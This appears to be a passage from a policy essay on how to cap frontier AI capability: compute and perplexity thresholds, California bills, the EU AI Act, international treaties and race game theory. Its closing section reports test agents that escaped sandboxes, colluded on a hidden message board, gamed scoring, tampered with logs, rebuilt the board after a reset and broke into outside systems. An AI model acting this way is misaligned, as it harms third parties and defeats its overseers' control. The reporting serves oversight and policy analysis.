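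On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, cast doubt on the higher figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, which was less than outsiders had generally guessed. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the essay's figures and Kaplan's prediction that a developer that put no limit on its own pace might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

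Under SB 53, a model below the compute threshold is not a "frontier model", so its developer has no duty to publish a transparency report before releasing it. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, since one larger model is enough. Replying to a LessWrong post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. If they did, the Californian threshold still covers the largest models but misses many just below them.

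The 10^26 compute threshold already missed some models when it was new. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AI Act and California's SB 53 also differ in how they describe the computation that counts towards their thresholds. The AI Act's preamble includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A developer that uses more computation to generate data and less for the final training run may therefore fall below California's threshold without reducing its total under the AI Act.

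The deeper problem is that developers can achieve more with the same amount of computation each year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency has been improving about sixfold a year. The table assumes that this rate continues and that a capability requires exactly 10^26 operations in December 2026. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, needed to complete the computation in 100 days if each performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

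| Date | Operations for the same capability | H100 chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10^26 | about 29,000 |
| December 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 4,800 |
| December 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 800 |
| December 2029 | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 130 |

After about 15 months, training a model with this capability takes less computation than the EU's threshold. By the end of 2029, a developer could reproduce the capability with less than a two-hundredth of the computation that triggers the American laws, on hardware that would fit in one room. By then, the best model that a company could train without crossing the American threshold would be equivalent to one that takes more than 2 × 10^28 operations to train today.

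The sixfold figure is an average over several years, and nobody knows whether it will hold. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, so small developers may gain more slowly than the table suggests. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could raise the rate.

A threshold would have to fall by about 14% every month to keep pace with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency. California's technology department must report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the definitions need updating, and the legislature then has to act. If the first report came out in January 2027, about 15 months after the governor signed the law, efficiency would have risen about ninefold by then. The European Commission can move faster because the AI Act lets it amend the European threshold without a new statute.

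The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, and Anthropic has called since June 2026 for one of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that this is about one-hundredth of the computation used for the leading models and would burden smaller companies to the advantage of richer ones. Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut the first point. The second is fair for a law based only on computation, but a revenue test like California's would exempt small companies from the costly duties, including any with a dangerous model.

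A compute threshold is therefore adequate for the modest purpose of picking out the companies that should publish frameworks and answer questions. A mistake there means some extra paperwork or a gap that officials can close later. If the same threshold defines what is banned, as in the draft treaties, a mistake could let through the very system the ban is meant to prevent.

### Perplexity as a limit

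OpenAI has proposed measuring something closer to intelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. The measure comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had argued for it eight days before Altman and Brockman's article in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

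Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that it did not see in training and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Engineers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning turns the model into an assistant or an agent.

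The measure is attractive because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as exams do, and is available to developers before the riskier second stage begins. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people have become measurably better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text. If the logarithms are natural, that is a perplexity of about 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss at every token.

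OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 is not far from that level, with a score of 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, the next model would have taken almost a year and a half to enter Pachocki's window. At the newer rate, it would enter the window in about two and a half months and leave it in four. A legislature could hardly pass a law in that time, which may be why the proposal is addressed to companies.

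Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. According to figures reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, 0.904, and o3's was barely lower at 0.902. Yet on an index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

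Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate tapers off at the end of training, or train partly on a different objective, without necessarily worsening the product they sell. But to look worse on a broad index of abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and an auditor has a better chance of catching that lie.

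The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would give laboratories an incentive to do heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers the more dangerous stage. Anthropic trains in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet, 2.79 for Opus and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

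This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes. It comes from four models made by one company. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better only during the test. There is also contrary evidence from OpenAI, which found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so the text that developers monitor reveals less. Capping pretraining would help keep that reasoning visible, whereas Kaplan hopes that better models will also be better monitors.

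The objection about reinforcement learning is the strongest of the three, and Pachocki had anticipated it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) count advances outside pretraining among four difficulties that Pachocki names in the essay proposing the limit. They take this difficulty as a sign that the proposal is incomplete, but still think adopting it would be better than not. But they also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that later training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the cap. If so, a limit on perplexity could fail to serve its purpose even if every developer complied with it.

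Larsen and colleagues illustrate how easy perplexity is to distort. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might disagree about subtler cases, such as a company that changes how it splits text into tokens for ordinary engineering reasons.

Figures from two companies are not directly comparable, even when both report honestly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. A neutral body could fix this problem by choosing a shared, secret set of texts and measuring uncertainty per character rather than per token.

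Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and a record of how much AI research AI itself is doing. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of staff. This approach would miss less than relying on a single number, but the rule would then depend on judgement and on the kinds of test whose limits the International AI Safety Report describes.

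### Drawing a line without solving alignment

Supporters of a ban can reply that most of these difficulties don't matter, because a ban needs only a line that developers can recognise. Poor tests would then support a ban, since without good ones nobody can responsibly certify systems beyond that line. This reply is correct about alignment, but it makes the ban depend on whether developers can recognise the line.

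A condition on release also avoids the need for a solution, but its effect depends on who bears the burden of proof. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft federal bill that would have the government block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. If officials had to prove that a model was dangerous, one that hid its abilities would go on sale. If developers had to prove to the same standard that a model was not dangerous, perhaps no frontier model would pass, and the condition would work as a ban.

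A rule that applies at release would also come too late to stop a model that caused harm, or designed its successor, before anyone outside the company could buy it. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model, which staff were already using, scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model.

Lawmakers setting a threshold must trade off how closely a measure tracks harm against how early it is available. They care about deaths and damage, but nobody can count those in advance. An index of abilities tracks harm more closely than a count of operations does, but a developer can measure it only once the model exists. Perplexity is available earlier but is easier to distort. Computation is available earliest, since an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, but it is the weakest indicator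 of what the model can do.

SB 27, a bill introduced in the California legislature on December 7, 2026, would set a different kind of limit. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain its two main mechanisms in *Analyzing SB 27*. Starting in April 2027, a developer could use only a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research, and it could not use a model to automate such research for a set period after the model's last change. Mowshowitz (2026), who also endorses the bill, notes in *RTFB* that it could lead to absolute limits on capability, with the government deciding where those limits move.

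Neither mechanism depends on a test of how dangerous a model is, which is a considerable advantage, because auditors can check budgets and computing logs instead. They would still have to decide what counts as research, since a company can use the same chips and much of the same data to improve a model and to serve customers. And a percentage slows a company down without setting a point at which it must stop.

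Lawmakers could set a hard cap on computation well below the dangerous level to allow for error. Suppose that a dangerous system would require 10^26 operations today and the cap is 10^24. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that hundredfold margin would last about two years and seven months. It would last longer if the cap also denied researchers the computing power they need for experiments, which produce most efficiency gains. The cap would do nothing about models that already exist.

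Larsen and colleagues worry that algorithmic ideas would continue to accumulate under a limit on large training runs, and that anyone who broke the limit or stole the ideas could use them. They would therefore restrict algorithmic research as well. Inspectors would then have to know what researchers were working on, in addition to how many chips they were running.

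## Which states are bound, and why others stay out

Even a well-drafted limit would restrain only developers in countries that had accepted it. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable anyone may make an AI system, and the one broad international treaty about AI is not in force. Older treaties cover some uses of AI without mentioning it. For example, a state that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention breaks it by making a biological weapon, whether or not an AI model helped. But a state can build AGI without breaching any of these older treaties.

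### A convention with one ratification

The broad treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, listed 21 signatories in October 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, and signatories are not bound until they ratify.

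The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are. The treaty enters into force at least three months after this requirement is met, according to the text in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

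According to a Council of Europe leaflet, all the G7 countries have signed. France, Germany and Italy do not appear on the list by name, so this claim presumably relies on the EU's signature. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified. China has not signed, and because it took no part in the drafting, it can't join until the treaty is in force. Even then it would need an invitation, which requires the existing parties' unanimous consent.

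Even if all these states joined, the treaty would cover little of the risk from AGI. National defence is outside its scope, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A military AGI project would therefore be exempt, and so would most of a company's work before release. Each party must consider whether to ban some uses of AI, but it makes that decision itself. A party can also leave the treaty on little more than three months' notice.

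Parties also choose how to regulate private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them. The EU will do so through the AI Act, so its ratification adds few, if any, duties for developers there. The treaty is better suited to its stated purpose of protecting human rights. For example, someone refused a benefit by a government algorithm should get enough information to contest the decision.

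### Declarations, and talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments have been more willing to sign documents without legal force. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025). The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

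The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, 2026, is more specific and has far fewer signers. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

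The United Nations has two new bodies for AI, and neither can impose rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is for discussion, and an international scientific panel assesses evidence. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel released its preliminary report. A separate UN group of experts is still discussing a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which would cover one military use of AI but not the development of AGI.

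The United States and China have so far agreed to little more than talks. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentions this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

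The incident channel could be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that this was an accident and share what it knew. But the channel doesn't restrict what either side builds. Nor does a general commitment to human control, since a government that expects to control its superintelligence can say it is already complying.

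| Instrument | Who has joined | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | not in force |
| Paris summit declaration (February 2025) | 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK | not binding |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | six countries and ten companies, without the US or China | not binding |
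| US–China understandings (September and November 2026) | the US and China | a dialogue and an incident channel, but no treaty |

### Proposals for something stronger

During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a declaration on frontier AI. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that 20 countries back it, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, while Aguirre counts 22. The signers want UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". On the day Canada's prime minister signed, Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

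A few days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said he wanted states to "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. In this kind of treaty, states first agree on principles and set up institutions, then negotiate detailed obligations. That makes joining easier but delays the difficult negotiations. The UN adopted its climate convention in 1992, but the first binding emission targets under it took effect only in 2005.

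Balakrishnan proposes testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He does not want a halt to AI development, and thinks it is too late for one because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies with frontier models stand to make. A treaty based on his proposals would be much weaker than the prohibition that Miotti and Aguirre want, but it might attract more states.

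At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He is about to leave office after a decade, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet that deadline. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action instead asked for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, since being left out of AI is also a danger for many of these governments.

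Canada proposes a Technology Stability Board, which its AI minister, Evan Solomon, says would evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney has in mind something like the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis. That body coordinates national regulators and recommends standards, but its decisions are not legally binding. A similar board for AI could start work without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, but it could keep an unsafe model off the market only where national regulators had the power to do so and followed its advice. On December 3, 2026, Solomon was still calling for the board to be created "very quickly" (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

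The EU is pressing for global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels sees a better chance of agreement since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly over concerns about AI and data centres. A friendlier Congress may help with domestic laws, but under the American constitution only the president can make treaties, with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and Trump has already rejected the idea.

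Only Singapore's proposal would clearly produce a new treaty, and nobody has published a negotiated text for it.

### Why a state may race although it fears the result

A government can want less risk and still refuse to join. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing to build superintelligence. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

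| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty wouldn't solve it, because each state would still gain by breaking its promise. A guaranteed penalty of more than 1 for racing would, because each state would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did.

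This table leaves out the danger that worries advocates of a treaty. Suppose that any race, whether one state or both take part, has a probability *p* of ending in a machine that nobody can control, and that this outcome is worth −6 to both states. Racing alone is now worth

4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

which is less than 3 once *p* is above 10%. With *p* at 20%, the payoffs become:

| | B restrains | B races |
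|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −1.2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1.2 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Each state now prefers restraint if the other also holds back. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, because staying out would leave A in the same danger with no chance of winning. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it can end in mutual restraint or in a race.

With these payoffs, A should hold back if it believes the probability that B will do so is above (1 − p)/9p. This threshold is 44% when *p* is 20%, but 81% when *p* is 12%. Verification is therefore much more useful in the second table than in the first, because proof that B is complying gives A a reason to comply in an assurance game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma A learns only that cheating would yield a payoff of 4.

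Governments may also disagree about which table describes their situation. If A puts the chance of losing control at 20% and B puts it at 5%, racing alone is worth 3.5 to B, so B will race. A will race too if it knows what B believes. A shared assessment of the danger could change what governments do even if it imposed no obligations. This is the best argument for the UN's scientific panel, and for the "shared understanding of emerging risks" that Guterres called for in Barbados.

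These tables describe a single decision, but states usually deal with each other for years and can respond to cheating by withdrawing cooperation later. That threat sustains many agreements. It is weaker here because a state that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage may not expect its rivals to be able to retaliate.

### Other reasons for staying out

Some states fear more than economic loss if they fall behind. Balakrishnan believes China sees AI through its history. It missed the industrial revolution and suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and it has "absolutely no intention" of missing out again, as Garekar quotes him. In terms of the tables, he is suggesting that China would assign a payoff far below zero to restraining itself while a rival races. It would then need much stronger assurance before agreeing to stop.

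A country with no frontier developer has a different reason to stay out, since it can benefit from a treaty without joining. Suppose a treaty would spare a small country harm worth 100, and its membership would raise the treaty's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Joining is then worth 0.1 to it. If paying for inspectors and turning away data centres would cost it 1, it will stay out and hope that everyone else joins. If 100 such countries reason this way, the treaty's chance of success falls by ten percentage points, and each country loses 10 to save 1.

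Other states are waiting for the great powers to act. When Solomon took office, he said Canada would not act alone if the United States and China had no interest in governing AI, according to the Canadian news site paNOW. By September 2026 his government was advocating an international board, but when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he talked about domestic matters instead. A middle-sized country that adopts strict rules alone may lose investment and barely change the global risk.

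### More racers, and better informed ones

The payoff tables have only two players, who know each other's options exactly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the number of competitors and the information they have can vary.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

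Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others do. The result depends on what the teams know, and *s* can never exceed 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With any more caution than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

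The next table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1 and μ is 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Racers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More racers make disaster more likely in every column, because each has less chance of winning if it is careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were also surprised to find that information increases the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take more risk for a small gain in speed, but one that knows it is slightly behind can win by doing so. A leader that knows this has to take risks too if it wants to stay ahead.

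This pattern does not hold for all values. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that each know only their own capability face a 56% chance of disaster, compared with 42% when everything is public. When enmity is very low, adding a third racer can make the outcome safer, because the winner is likely to be more capable and can be more cautious. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything and that safety always reduces speed. It is more useful for seeing whether a change might raise or lower the risk than for predicting the chance of a real disaster.

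Evidence from inspectors that a rival is keeping to a treaty's limit helps in the assurance game, but detailed news of how close that rival is to AGI could encourage a last sprint. Inspectors could limit this danger by reporting only whether a state has crossed a line. Reducing enmity may be an alternative to reducing the number of racers. In the model, with five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. A credible promise to share the benefits of AGI might have this effect, since states would have less to lose if a rival won the race.

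### Whether a few states would be enough

Supporters of a treaty can reply that few states need to join. Miotti's case for a ban relies on the fact that advanced chips come from a handful of firms. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. The leading developers are American, and their nearest rivals are Chinese. An agreement among half a dozen governments could therefore cover almost all frontier training.

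This is a strong argument, since reaching an agreement among a few countries is a much smaller problem than reaching one among 190. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues build on it by designing their agreement around a coalition led by the United States and China. But the concentration of frontier development also makes those two governments indispensable. As a hypothetical example, American companies might account for 70% of the risk from frontier training, Chinese companies for 25%, and everyone else for 5%. A treaty between the two powers would then cover 95% of the risk, while a treaty among all other countries would cover 5%. The governments that have signed the most declarations have little frontier development to restrain, and the United States, which has the most, has rejected global control.

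The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan supply the chips, and could in principle limit their sales without the United States and China. But all three depend on the United States for their security, and would find it hard to deny chips to American companies. Taiwan also probably could not sign a UN treaty on AI, because it is not a UN member, most states do not recognise it, and China claims it. It would have to consent through its own laws or a separate arrangement.

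A small coalition may also be enough only for now. As algorithms become more efficient, a developer needs fewer chips each year to reach the same capability. Many more countries could eventually host a dangerous training run, and a company that disliked the treaty could move to one of them. The coalition would then have to add members or keep chips and trained models away from everyone outside it. Models are already difficult to contain, since the best downloadable ones trail the closed frontier by only a few months.

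Concentration matters less for harms that don't require frontier training. Criminals can use AI for fraud from any country with an internet connection, and a government can use an imported model to watch its own citizens. An agreement among a few chip-making states also wouldn't determine what happens to a clerk in Brazil whose employer automates the office. For these risks, the relevant states are those where people use AI or are harmed by it, which is nearly all of them.

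### Internationalising only some issues

Not all of these harms need a common rule. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Claire Dennis, Stephen Clare and colleagues, 2024) argues that international cooperation is complex and costly, so states should reserve it for the issues where it helps most. It gives four reasons to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies that can escape a rule by moving, governments that lack the capacity to regulate alone, and systems or standards that need to work together.

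By these criteria, they find strong benefits in international oversight of companies that provide computing power, and in common approaches to evaluating models, monitoring incidents, managing risk and tracing where AI-generated content comes from. They find smaller or mixed benefits for data privacy, bias, the distribution of chips and the sharing of models. A government can protect its own job applicants by banning biased hiring software, whatever its neighbours do, but it can't protect its citizens in the same way from a pathogen that someone designs abroad.

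The current proposals largely fit this approach. Canada's board would evaluate models, and the Paris Call and the US–China channel both deal with incidents. States can agree on these measures more easily than on a cap, because a state can share testing methods and report accidents without slowing down, so it could still race in the first payoff table.

Dennis and colleagues ask where states would benefit from cooperating, not where the danger is greatest or where a rival would agree. Their list weakens the case for regulating everything globally, since national law may do as well or better on many of the ordinary risks. The race to superintelligence meets at least two of their criteria, because the harm would cross every border and developers could move abroad. But the United States and China would have to give up more on this issue than on any other.

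## How far national laws reach companies and incidents abroad

Without a treaty, the closest thing to a rule for developers everywhere is a national law that also covers companies or conduct abroad. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to give an AI law this reach. Its first serious test began in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from two Californian companies broke into other organisations' computers.

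### Making law and enforcing it

A state has much wider power to make law about conduct abroad than to enforce it there. The classic source for this is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. A year earlier, the French steamer *Lotus* had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people aboard the Turkish ship. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch and convicted him. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a foreigner for an act outside Turkey. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

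The court gave states wide discretion to apply their laws to people and acts outside their territory, unless a specific rule forbids it. But without permission, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could apply its law to French sailors on the high seas, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest one. It was able to arrest the officer because his ship sailed into a Turkish port.

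Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, and most governments now expect a country to have some real link to the conduct it regulates, such as harm on its own soil. The limit on enforcement still applies. If the French parliament banned large training runs in Texas, the ban would affect a company there only if it had an office, a bank account or customers in France that it did not want to lose.

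### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The AI Act reaches foreign developers mostly through sales. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first makes a model available there commercially, and a free service counts if it is part of a business. The European Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include access through a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and an app in an app store. An American developer that lets people in Lyon use its chatbot therefore falls under the Act.

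The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a European lender relying on a credit score that a company produces in Lagos or Nairobi. This provision covers AI systems, meaning complete applications, and does not mention the models inside them. According to the European Commission, systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, whoever builds them.

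Foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, whom officials can hold responsible for the required paperwork. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, explains in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

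The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and require changes, according to the law firm WSGR. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

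The AI Office has said it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If a company then offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle this way. This helps a regulator dealing with a company on another continent, because the company has agreed to the remedy.

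All of these powers operate inside the EU. If the Commission withdraws a model from the market, its developer can still train, use and sell it everywhere else. A fine depends on worldwide turnover, but the Commission can collect it only from money or property within its reach. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin and paying customers across Europe, so the Commission would have plenty to collect from.

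### The agents that broke out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to stay in its own sandbox, a closed test environment. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, and also tried to tamper with logs.

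OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls, ran code on 41 of the machines behind Hugging Face's service and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also got into other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On October 1, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

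An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their sandbox, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. After finding the message board, OpenAI reset it and closed the holes that had made it possible. According to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days.

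Faisal reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. It halted all such tests on July 23 and told the affected organisations four days later.

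Nearly everything the public knows about these events comes from the two companies or from people they let in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Two were from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the week of July 7 to 13, so the warnings in May and June were outside their remit. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and certified flights.

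### What the AI Office has asked

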